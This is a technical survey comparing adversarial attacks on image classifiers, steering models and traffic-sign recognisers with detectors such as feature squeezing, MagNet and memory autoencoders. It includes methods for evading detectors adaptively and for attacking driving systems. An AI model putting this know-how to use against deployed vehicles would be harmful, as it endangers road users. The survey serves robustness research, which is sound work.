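The phrase "input transformation" can refer to two kinds of attack and to a group of defences:

- A transformation attack filters, rotates, shifts or warps the image until the classifier gets it wrong. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, study rotations and shifts. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, study warping.
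- Other attackers add ordinary pixel noise but choose it so that it still works after someone rotates, rescales or photographs the image. Athalye and colleagues did this in 2018 by optimising the average result over many random transformations.
- A transformation defence alters every incoming image in the hope of removing adversarial noise. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) includes one that replaces the image with a similar one that has less fine-scale variation.

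The use of "input transformation" can differ even within one paper. In *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021) attack a classifier with photo filters but use the term for a defence, citing a study of JPEG compression. A detector described as robust to input transformations may therefore never have been tested on rotated images.

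### How rotations and warps fool a classifier

Engstrom and colleagues describe each attack with three numbers: a horizontal shift $\delta u$, a vertical shift $\delta v$ and an angle $\theta$. If $T$ applies the shift and rotation to the image $x$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\ J\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss for the correct class $y$. They allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack tries five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 775 versions of each image. It lowered accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

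Trying every combination worked better than following the gradient, because the loss has many local peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. It also requires only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

The warping attack, which Xiao and colleagues call stAdv, gives each pixel of the new image its own displacement and takes its brightness from the displaced position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest. It minimises the sum of a misclassification loss, like that of Carlini and Wagner, and a smoothness penalty:

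$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{flow}}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{\big(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)}\big)^2+\big(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)}\big)^2}.$$

Here $(\Delta u^{(p)},\Delta v^{(p)})$ is the displacement of pixel $p$, and $N(p)$ is the set of its neighbours. The penalty rises when neighbouring pixels move differently. It is zero when the whole image shifts by the same amount, however much the pixel values change. In targeted tests, stAdv succeeded at least 99.95% of the time on three MNIST classifiers, and 99.56% and 98.84% of the time on two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

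The usual distances exaggerate how much warping changes an image. Suppose a white vertical stroke on a black background is one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. If the attacker shifts it one pixel to the right, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3, which is more than the 5.6 produced by changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.2. But handwritten digits have strokes in both positions, so an autoencoder trained on them should reconstruct the two images about equally well. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that people barely notice the warped digits because natural handwriting varies in the same way.

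Xiao and colleagues claim that the warped images made by their method, stAdv, are harder to detect with current defences. However, the defences they set out to analyse are forms of adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust but does not flag suspicious images. A limited search found no test of stAdv against feature squeezing, an autoencoder detector or a memory module.

### Rotated images against feature squeezing and MagNet

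Aldahdooh and colleagues included a static rotation-and-translation attack in their comparison of detectors. Their detection rates count only the images that fooled the classifier. They tested MagNet's reconstruction-error detectors without its divergence detectors or reformer. SVHN is a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs.

| Data | Feature squeezing, detection rate | Feature squeezing, false positive rate | MagNet, detection rate | MagNet, false positive rate |
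|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.5% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.5% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| SVHN | 32.6% | 5.1% | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

MagNet's reconstruction error was almost useless here. On Tiny ImageNet it flagged rotated images less often than normal ones, possibly because rotation blends neighbouring pixels and removes some of the fine detail, which is hardest for an autoencoder to reconstruct. MagNet's thresholds were also strict. Looser ones would have caught more attacks on the other three data sets but raised more false alarms.

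Feature squeezing did better, but it still missed at least two thirds of the attacks on the three colour sets. A median filter doesn't turn a rotated image upright, so the classifier usually gets the same misleading picture twice. The detector reacts only if filtering happens to change the wrong prediction. On MNIST, the threshold is so low that even a small change is enough. The limits on MNIST were also generous. The rotation setting was 60, presumably in degrees, which is twice what Engstrom and colleagues allowed and too much to count as a slight alteration.

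The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the classifier still labelled 52.6% of the transformed images correctly, compared with 3% under Engstrom and colleagues' exhaustive search. Aldahdooh and colleagues had trained their classifiers on randomly altered copies of the images, but that probably explains only part of the difference, because Engstrom and colleagues found that such training made CIFAR-10 classifiers only slightly more robust. A stronger search could find images that fool the classifier more firmly and are harder for feature squeezing to catch, but this comparison does not test that.

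SFAD, another detector in the comparison, caught 92.9% of the rotated images on CIFAR-10, although at a higher false positive rate of 10.9%. It is trained without adversarial examples and processes features from the protected classifier's hidden layers. These features therefore contain signs of the attack that pixel reconstruction misses.

### Photo filters against feature squeezing

Baia and colleagues used imitations of five Instagram filters, called Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark, which alter brightness, contrast and colour. Each filter has an intensity setting and a strength $s$ that mixes the filtered image $x^*$ with the original:

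$$(1-s)\,x+s\,x^* .$$

The attack is universal, meaning that it applies the same sequence of filters with the same settings to every image. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the sequence. It starts with ten random sequences, combines and alters them, and keeps the best, while an inner search tunes the settings of each filter. The algorithm scores a sequence by how many predictions it changes and how many of the filtered images are flagged by feature squeezing. The attack is therefore adaptive, although the attacker needs only the outputs of the classifier and the detector.

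Baia and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 with one small convolutional network. They chose the filters using the first 200 test images and applied them to the other 9,800. They tried three methods for the inner search. The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that feature squeezing flagged.

| Inner search | Attack success, 200 images | Detection rate, 200 images | Attack success, 9,800 images | Detection rate, 9,800 images |
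|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70.0% | 2.1% | 63.7% | 3.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5% | 2.9% | 63.8% | 3.4% |
| Random changes, better version kept | 61.0% | 5.7% | 56.3% | 4.5% |

The filters found with the genetic algorithm changed the prediction on about 6,250 of the 9,800 images, and the detector flagged about 210 of those. It missed the other 6,040 or so, which make up 61.6% of the test images. The results on these new images are close to those on the 200 used for the search, so the filters also work on images they were not fitted to.

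Baia and colleagues compare these results with the 84.5% of attacks that Xu and colleagues detected on CIFAR-10. The comparison shows that the attack works, but not how much of the difference comes from using filters, because the search was also designed to avoid detection and Baia and colleagues report no filter attack that ignored the detector. They also used a different classifier, and their threshold appears to be 1.7547, well above the 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used. At 1.7547, the detector flags an image only if squeezing moves more than about 88% of the probability between classes.

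They also give no false positive rate. If the detector flags 5% of normal images, as Xu and colleagues intended, it flags them more often than it flags successful filter attacks.

Baia and colleagues count an attack as successful when the filtered image gets a different label from the original, whether or not the original label was correct. Changing the label on a picture of a cat from "dog" to "cat" therefore counts as a success. They limited the filter settings after inspecting sample images, but they did not ask people to judge the results, and they left automatic measures of image quality to future work. With the evolution strategy, three filters changed 46.5% of predictions and five changed 70%.

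The squeezers have little to remove from a filtered image. Suppose a filter brightens a patch of pixels from 0.40 to 0.52. Median smoothing returns 0.52 because the neighbouring pixels have changed too. Rounding to 5 bits turns 0.40 into 0.39 and leaves 0.52 nearly the same, so almost the whole change remains. If the classifier gives the wrong answer for the brighter image, it will probably give the same answer for the squeezed copy.

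### What autoencoders and memories should do with filtered images

A limited search found no tests of autoencoder detectors or memory modules against filter attacks, and no tests of memory modules against rotated images, so this part gives only expected results.

A filter that adds 0.12 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes it by an L2 distance of 6.7, more than twenty times that of a typical L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. An autoencoder trained on photographs taken in varied light may still rebuild the brighter image with the same error. The full-size autoencoder that Meng and Chen built for CIFAR-10 should easily reproduce an even change in brightness. Reconstruction error could reveal the filter only if it created colours or contrasts that are rare in the training images.

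MagNet's divergence detectors probably won't flag these images either. If the rebuilt copy has the same colours and tilt as the input, the classifier's two predictions should agree. The reformer probably won't help, because it would pass a faithful copy of the misleading image to the classifier. The autoencoder that Vacanti and Van Looveren train to preserve predictions has no obvious advantage here, because it isn't trained to undo a rotation or a filter.

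A memory module should react more strongly to unusual transformations. If the module designed by Gong and colleagues stores patterns of upright digits, it should distort a digit rotated by 60 degrees and produce a high reconstruction error. But it would also distort a normal digit in slanted handwriting, which might cause a false alarm. The memory probably already includes ordinary changes in brightness.

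If a rotation causes the selector in Memory Defense to choose the wrong class, the decoder will use patterns from that class. The resulting mismatch might help a detector, but Memory Defense is designed to purify images, and using the wrong patterns would tend to confirm the wrong label. Training the selector on PGD examples may not help, since Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel noise does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts.

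*MsMemoryGAN* (2024), a memory-based method that cleans adversarial palm-vein images, replaces the usual pixel loss with losses meant to capture how realistic an image looks. It still relies on adversarial samples being reconstructed poorly from stored patterns, which a transformation attack would undermine if it produced another plausible image.

### AdvGAN

A limited search found no test of AdvGAN against feature squeezing, an autoencoder detector or a memory module on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a similar image set. The tests it did find on such sets used AdvGAN against undefended classifiers and adversarially trained ones. Researchers have also used AdvGAN against detectors for steering models.

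In the AdvGAN paper, Xiao and colleagues limit each pixel's change to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. They also attack classifiers through a substitute model. When they keep updating the substitute with the generator's latest images, the attack succeeds in 90.1% to 94.0% of cases on three MNIST classifiers and in 78.5% and 81.8% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. With a substitute trained only on normal images, the CIFAR-10 rates fall to 10.3% and 13.3%.

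In the defence tests, the attacker prepared images for an ordinary classifier and submitted them to one trained on adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues used five kinds of classifier, each with three forms of adversarial training. AdvGAN fooled the classifier more often than FGSM and an optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was an MNIST classifier trained on iterated attacks, which FGSM fooled 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. These results suggest that AdvGAN's perturbations differ from the noise such classifiers have learned to resist in ways that help the attack, but they don't measure how often a detector would catch its images.

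People could not spot the changes AdvGAN made. Xiao and colleagues used it to alter 100 larger photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel value and showed each next to its original. In 500 comparisons, people chose the altered version as the more realistic one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. A detector might still catch the changes, because an autoencoder may react to patterns that people overlook.

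The size of a perturbation gives a rough estimate of how much it raises reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74. If a normal image has an error of 3 and the autoencoder removes the whole change, the error typically rises to about 3.5. Normal images in the earlier example had errors from 2 to 5, so reconstruction error alone should detect such changes poorly.

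On MNIST, the limit of 0.3 allows a much larger change. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that MagNet's reconstruction detectors caught every FGSM image with changes of 0.25. AdvGAN images with changes of a similar size may be harder to catch, because some of its MNIST perturbations highlight the digit's own strokes, and an autoencoder could rebuild a slightly bolder digit well.

Feature squeezing should do well on MNIST because its black-and-white filter reverses most pixel changes of up to 0.3. The outcome on CIFAR-10 is less certain because Xiao and colleagues set the attack's confidence to zero. Some images may therefore be close to the border between two classes, where squeezing can restore the correct label without raising the score above the threshold.

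Memory Defense's performance against AdvGAN depends heavily on how often the attack misleads the selector. In tests on two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on iterated attacks, AdvGAN fooled them 29.5% and 20.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% and 14.9% for FGSM. A selector with similar training could therefore choose the wrong patterns more often under AdvGAN than FGSM.

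## Tests on driving models and traffic signs

A steering model outputs an angle instead of a class, so testers have to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. Deng and colleagues use a shift of more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. They measure the shift from the model's prediction on the original image, not from the angle a human driver chose.

An attack counts as successful if it shifts the predicted steering angle by more than 0.3. If the model predicts 0.10 for a road image, an attack that raises the prediction to 0.41 succeeds, while one that raises it to 0.39 fails, although the car would follow almost the same wrong path. Deng and colleagues justify the limit by drawing the paths on a road image, where a shift of 0.3 clearly takes the car off course. They also found that the success rates of all five of their attacks begin to fall once the limit reaches 0.3. That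 drop may partly reflect how they built the attacks, which aim for a shift of about that size. On one image, an optimisation attack moved the angle from −0.04 to 0.27, just past the limit.

### What changes when the output is an angle

The usual Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool do not carry over directly, because both rely on classes and a steering model has none. Deng and colleagues left both out and adapted an older optimisation attack, which solves

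$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 + J\big(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\ f(x)+\Delta\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted angle for the original image and $\Delta$ is the shift the attacker wants. The loss $J$ is high when the prediction on the altered image is far from the target angle $f(x)+\Delta$. The clipping function keeps pixel values in the valid range.

Some detectors also need adapting when the model predicts a steering angle instead of a class. Reconstruction error depends only on the image, so it works unchanged. Feature squeezing can compare two predicted angles instead of two lists of class probabilities. MagNet's divergence detectors and the class-by-class table in Memory Defense have no direct equivalent, because they need classes.

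Some ways of cleaning an image can't be used with driving models. Rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change its label, but rotating a road image changes the correct steering angle, so Deng and colleagues excluded defences that rotate the input.

### Feature squeezing on three steering models

Deng and colleagues used the Udacity data set of road images from a car's front camera, with 33,805 images for training and 5,614 for testing. They trained three networks to predict steering angles. Nvidia designed DAVE-2 for this task, Epoch did well in a public steering competition, and VGG16 is a large image classifier that they adapted to output an angle. The networks had root mean square errors between 0.091 and 0.106, about half that of a model that always predicts 0.

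The tests used five attacks. IT-FGSM is an iterated form of FGSM that pushes the steering angle towards a target. The optimisation attack and AdvGAN make a new perturbation for each image, and each also has a universal version that adds one fixed perturbation to every image. The table gives the share of images on which each attack moved the angle by more than 0.3. The last column gives the range of this share across all six pairings in which perturbations made on one model were used on another.

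| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 | Transferred to another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% | not tested |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% | not tested |
| Optimisation, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.5% to 30.0% |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 0.7% to 8.4% |

AdvGAN's perturbations resemble lane markings, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned which road features determine the steering angle. AdvGAN could also change a pixel value by up to 0.3, while IT-FGSM, which took five steps of 0.01, could change it by at most 0.05. Part of AdvGAN's advantage may therefore come from being allowed to make larger changes.

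Attacks made for one steering model succeeded on others about 4% of the time on average, whereas adversarial images often transfer well between classifiers. Deng and colleagues infer that keeping a steering model's details secret offers real protection. They suggest that the attacks transferred poorly because different steering models fit the data in different ways, but say that this needs testing.

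The detector makes two simplified copies of each image, one with the colour depth reduced to 4 bits and one with 2-by-2 median smoothing. It flags the image if either copy changes the predicted steering angle by more than a threshold. The researchers tried four thresholds and plotted the results, but gave numbers for only two.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
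| 0.01 | almost all | 40% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.10 | much lower, plotted only | plotted only |
| 0.15 | much lower, plotted only | plotted only |

In their summary, Deng and colleagues report that feature squeezing detected all five attacks with more than 78% recall but a false positive rate of up to 40%. The detailed results show that these figures come from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.05, which they consider the best setting, the false positive rate was only 5%. The 78% figure also doesn't reflect differences between the models. Detection was worse on VGG16 and fell faster as the threshold rose.

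Squeezing barely weakens a successful attack that escapes detection at a threshold of 0.05. The attack moved the angle by more than 0.3, and neither simplified copy moved it back by more than 0.05, so steering by either copy would still leave the model at least 0.25 away from its original angle. Some of the missed attacks may have been failures, which change the angle too little for squeezing to undo much. Deng and colleagues appear to count all adversarial images, including failures, and about 84% of the IT-FGSM images failed on VGG16.

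A 5% false positive rate is a bigger problem on the road than in a collection of separate photographs. With a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, it would produce one false alarm per second on average, and a 40% rate would produce eight. Requiring several alarms in a row may not filter these out, because neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms probably come in runs too.

Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker has installed malware that alters images between the camera and the model. They therefore also tried a detector that monitors the car's graphics processor for extra work. It could detect IT-FGSM and the optimisation attack, which compute gradients for every image. The universal attacks create almost no extra work to detect, because the attacker prepares those perturbations in advance.

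### An autoencoder with a memory for DAVE-2

Shibly and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Driving Model Resistant to Adversarial Attack*, placed an autoencoder with a memory module in front of DAVE-2 to purify each camera image before it reaches the steering model. They used the same Udacity images and limit of 0.3. A discriminator, like the one in AdvGAN, helps train the autoencoder to produce realistic images.

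The memory in Shibly and colleagues' model constrains the decoder less than MemAE's does. Its formula has no step that removes the small weights, so the decoder can receive a blend of all the stored vectors. In their equations, the decoder receives only a mixture of stored vectors, but their description of the network sends part of the encoder's code straight to the decoder's first layer and combines only the rest with features from the memory. A perturbation could reach the rebuilt image through that direct route.

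The tests covered four kinds of attack. A hijacking attack changes the steering angle. The other three make an object detector miss objects (vanishing), report objects that aren't there (fabrication) or give objects the wrong names (mislabelling). The abstract describes all four as attacks on DAVE-2, but DAVE-2 outputs only a steering angle, so the last three must have targeted a separate object detector.

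The table gives the defence success rates. "White-box" and "black-box" here refer to the attacker's knowledge of the driving model. The paper does not describe an attack designed to get past the memory.

| Attack | FGSM, white-box | AdvGAN, white-box | FGSM, black-box | AdvGAN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 93.8% | 91.2% | 71.3% | 63.1% |
| Vanishing | 63.97% | 48.49% | 71.43% | 63.74% |
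| Fabrication | 61.3% | 52.2% | 69.1% | 60.0% |

Shibly and colleagues report 69.5% for mislabelling in the white-box test and 74.1% in the black-box test, but do not make clear which attack each figure covers.

Only the white-box hijacking results exceed 90%. In the white-box vanishing test, the defence stopped fewer than half of the AdvGAN attacks, and adversarial training did better than the memory. The hijacking results are also puzzling because the defence did far worse against the black-box attacker than the white-box one. An attacker who knows less should be easier to stop, as happened in the vanishing and fabrication tests.

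In the black-box hijacking test, feature squeezing had a defence success rate of 35.7% against FGSM and 31.6% against AdvGAN, the lowest rates of the methods compared. Shibly and colleagues do not say which threshold or squeezers they used. An ordinary autoencoder also did worse than their system against every attack, but their system has a discriminator as well as a memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory.

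The paper reports its main black-box results inconsistently. The abstract gives 74.1% for FGSM and 64.4% for AdvGAN, but the body gives 71.3% and 63.1% for hijacking. The conclusion repeats the abstract's figures in the opposite order. The body also gives 74.1% as the black-box result for mislabelling, so the abstract may have combined results from different tests.

The two studies report similar white-box results for the undefended DAVE-2 but very different black-box results. In the white-box tests by Shibly and colleagues, FGSM hijacked the model 33.2% of the time and AdvGAN 97.2%, while Deng and colleagues measured 31.8% and 99.5%. In the black-box tests, Shibly and colleagues report 87.7% for AdvGAN. Deng and colleagues measured 0.1% when they transferred AdvGAN images to DAVE-2 from either of their other models, and about 4% on average over all transferred attacks.

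The attacker's substitute model could explain some of that gap. A near-copy of DAVE-2 trained on the same images should produce attacks that transfer much better than those from a network with a different design. Shibly and colleagues mention a substitute model but do not describe it.

The two studies also disagree about adversarial training. After Deng and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 on adversarial images, AdvGAN still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. Shibly and colleagues say their defence beat adversarial training by 24.7% against AdvGAN in the white-box hijacking test, which implies that adversarial training stopped at least two thirds of the attacks. The rates above 90% should be repeated independently before anyone relies on them, because the studies conflict this much on the same model and images.

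Speed is another obstacle. Shibly and colleagues measured a delay of 0.743 seconds and acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation. If that is the delay for each image, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 10 metres before the steering model received the cleaned image.

### Reconstruction error while the car is moving

Hussain and Hong (2023), in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that researchers should test driving models while they drive, because a wrong steering angle changes what the camera sees next, an effect that is missing from tests on recorded images. They evaluated an autoencoder detector with DAVE-2 in a simulator.

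Hussain and Hong trained an autoencoder on normal road images. Their detector flags a frame if the mean squared error between the frame and the autoencoder's reconstruction exceeds 0.035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical error of 0.19 per value, or about 48 of 256 brightness levels.

Small perturbations can easily stay below such a threshold. Changing every pixel value by 0.05 typically adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error, a fourteenth of the threshold, even if the autoencoder removes the whole change. The detector would catch the attack only if the normal image's error was already close to the threshold.

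Hussain and Hong used natural noise and modified versions of three attacks that don't need gradients. The square attack changes randomly placed squares in the image. HopSkipJump and the boundary attack start from a heavily altered image and shrink the change while keeping the model's output wrong. In their abstract, Hussain and Hong report a true positive rate of 93% for the detector on these three attacks, but they don't give a false positive rate alongside it.

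They also define four measures for use during a drive:

- The attack success rate records whether the attack moved the steering angle, with a negative sign for a shift to the left.
- The true detection rate concerns the adversarial frames that the detector flags. Hussain and Hong describe it as rising by one for each hit and falling by one for each miss. Taken literally, 93 hits and 7 misses would give 86, not 93.
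- The false detection rate concerns adversarial frames that the detector accepts as normal and that also push the steering angle past a limit. It therefore counts missed attacks, not false alarms.
- The normal driving rate is the share of the route that the car drives without any deviation in its steering angle.

The false detection rate excludes missed attacks that do not affect the steering, which is sensible. But none of the four measures counts normal frames that the detector wrongly flags. A detector that flagged every frame would have a perfect true detection rate and no false detections by these definitions.

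Hussain and Hong tested too few attacks to support their conclusion that autoencoders can detect any kind of perturbation-based attack. In the earlier static tests on CIFAR-10, reconstruction error did no better than chance at detecting the smallest perturbations, and the high threshold gives no reason to expect better results here.

### Traffic signs

Recognising traffic signs is an image classification task, so methods tested on the standard image sets apply directly. Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, chose this task because a car usually reads signs with its cameras alone. A laser scanner can confirm that an obstacle exists, but not whether a sign shows a speed limit of 30 or 80.

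The traffic sign tests used a German collection of about 50,000 sign images in 43 classes, resized to 50 by 50 pixels. The classifier labelled 98.8% of normal test images correctly. FGSM with changes of 0.1 per pixel value lowered its accuracy to 25.5%, and PGD lowered it further.

The first of the three autoencoders learns only from normal signs and detects attacks by reconstruction error. At a change of 0.1, it had a precision of 94.9% and a recall (detection rate) of 93.86%. If the test used equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%.

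Martinović and colleagues found that this detector works poorly against small changes. Changing every pixel value by 0.1 adds nearly 300 times as much to the mean squared error as changing it by 0.006. In their abstract, they nevertheless describe the defence as strong even at low attack strengths.

Another autoencoder cleans adversarial images, having been trained on pairs of adversarial and original images to reproduce the original. Cleaning raised accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points against FGSM (at a perturbation of 0.04) and about 30 points against PGD (at 0.03). Martinović and colleagues consider the FGSM gain inadequate for a self-driving car. The autoencoder may do even worse against an attack absent from its training data.

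For small perturbations, they added an autoencoder that rebuilds the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the image. A change of 0.006, about one and a half brightness levels, altered those features by 30% on average, and a change of 0.02 altered them by 81%. This fits the earlier finding by Wójcik and colleagues that attacks become easier to detect deeper in the network.

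The feature autoencoder detected 72% to 100% of attacks, depending on their strength, but it also flagged about 70% of normal signs. A detector that flagged 70% of signs at random would catch 70% of attacks, so 72% is barely better than chance. At a change of 0.1, the feature autoencoder caught every attack, while the ordinary autoencoder caught 94%, with far fewer false alarms if the estimated rate of 5% is right.

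Martinović and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a manipulated stop sign could cause an accident, while a false alarm leads only to a cautious response, such as asking a person to take over. But with false alarms at 70% of ordinary signs, the car would ask for help so often that the driver would soon learn to ignore the requests.

### Squeezing in a production driving system

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system. The model estimates, among other things, the distance to the vehicle in front. The attacks altered only the part of the image that shows that vehicle. The tests used recorded video, so the model's errors did not affect how a car drove.

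The researchers applied median smoothing and colour reduction to clean the images, not to detect attacks. They also tried random resizing, padding and noise, as well as a diffusion model, which restores an image by removing noise in steps. The table shows the average error in metres when the vehicle was at most 20 metres away. A positive error means the model overestimated the distance. Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and CAP-Attack updates its perturbation from frame to frame as the vehicle moves.

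| Attack | No cleaning | Median smoothing | Colour reduction | Random changes | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.34 | 17.60 | 19.47 | 4.62 | 6.60 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 25.57 | 28.87 | 5.04 | 4.98 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 25.55 | 28.17 | 4.73 | 8.42 |

Neither feature squeezer makes the distance estimate safe. After median smoothing, the model still overestimated the distance to a vehicle by more than 25 metres under the Auto-PGD attack, and colour reduction slightly increased the error under FGSM.

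The random changes and the diffusion model worked much better at close range. With random changes, however, the driving model underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by more than 20 metres, which could make a car brake for no reason. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, a delay Chen and colleagues call unacceptable, while the simpler filters took about 0.02 seconds.

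A squeezer that fails to clean an image may still help detect the attack. Median smoothing changed the average error by almost 9 metres under Auto-PGD, but by only about 0.3 metres at the same range under weak random noise, which barely affects the model. A detector that compares the distance estimates before and after smoothing might therefore catch many Auto-PGD images. FGSM images would be harder to detect, since smoothing changed their average error by only 0.74 metres. Chen and colleagues did not test such a detector, and larger changes in individual frames could cancel out in their averages.

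### Driving in a closed loop

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, measured how attacks affect a whole drive in CARLA, a simulator in which the car's steering changes what its cameras record next. They attacked the cameras of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, but not their other sensors. One attack blurs the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured strips that imitate electromagnetic interference, and a third adds faint patterns that make object detectors detect things that aren't there.

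The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. The table shows the scores under the blur attack, with the simulator running at 20 frames a second.

| Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.13 |
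| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Blurring fewer than two frames a second was enough to lower Transfuser's score to 36, the same score that two collisions with other vehicles would produce. Detection therefore can't depend on an attack lasting many frames in a row.

The results for the other attacks are less regular. Interfuser scored 100 when medium-strength interference affected every frame, but 74.24 without an attack. In the normal run, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues used one 1,130-metre route and reported a single score for each setting, so one collision can change the apparent ranking of the attacks.

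The AD2 detector checks whether the pictures from three overlapping cameras agree with each other and with the previous frame, rather than rebuilding or simplifying images. It learns from labelled examples of all three attacks. On 4,450 test cases from a different route, it correctly identified every normal case and every attack. Two anomaly detectors that had not learned from attacks reliably separated only the blur, and they labelled nearly all the normal images as interference.

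AD2's perfect result covers only the three attacks it was trained on. Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. AD2 raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal cases, which is encouraging, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

The detector takes 0.16 milliseconds per case, which is fast enough for a moving car. Sahu and colleagues tested it on recorded images without connecting it to the driving system, so their experiments measure how much the attacks reduce the driving score but not how much of that loss a detector would recover. They suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but they leave that for future work.

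## Tests by attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. A detector that catches most static attacks may still fail against an adaptive one. Suppose 100 alterations of a picture all fool the classifier, and the detector flags 98 of them. An attacker who picks one at random escapes detection 2% of the time, but an attacker who can compute the detector's score can pick one of the two it misses and escape every time.

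Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, combine the two goals in one search:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_c(x') + d\,\ell_d(x'),\qquad \ell_d(x')=\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\ 0\big).$$

The first term is the size of the change, and $\ell_c$ falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's class. $D_j$ is the score from detector $j$ and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. If the threshold is 0.03 and the image scores 0.05, the detector term is 0.02. When the score falls to the threshold, this term is zero and the search can focus on reducing the other two.

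*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about the specific defence.

### Feature squeezing

*Adversarial Example Defenses* tested an early version of feature squeezing against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the defence. The researchers drew 100 random test images from each data set and attacked those that the classifier labelled correctly, counting any wrong class as a success. The attack succeeded on every image in every test in the table below, which gives the average L2 size of the change to the image.

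| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit, 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing alone (3 by 3, 2 by 2) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector using colour reduction and 2-by-2 smoothing | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing did not increase how much the attacker had to change an image, although it had been the best single squeezer in the static tests on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images in those tests were fragile because the attacks had not taken smoothing into account.

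The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging than the MNIST result. A change of 0.601 is typically about three brightness levels per pixel value, which is hard to see. The altered images also had an average detector score of 0.168, below the original images' 0.225, so a lower threshold would not have helped much. On MNIST, a change of 4.76 equals turning about 23 pixels from black to white. A person might well notice this, though the researchers call it very small.

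These sizes are upper limits on what an attacker needs. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combined detector succeeded with a smaller change than the attack on colour reduction alone, even though an image that evades the combined detector must nearly always still fool the classifier after colour reduction. The search against colour reduction therefore missed some smaller changes that would have worked.

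In the MNIST test, the altered images scored 0.209 on average, below the threshold of 0.3076. The later version of the detector, with a threshold of 0.0029, would probably have flagged most of them. On CIFAR-10 the later threshold was 1.14, far above the altered images' scores, but the later detector also included non-local smoothing, which this attack was not tested against.

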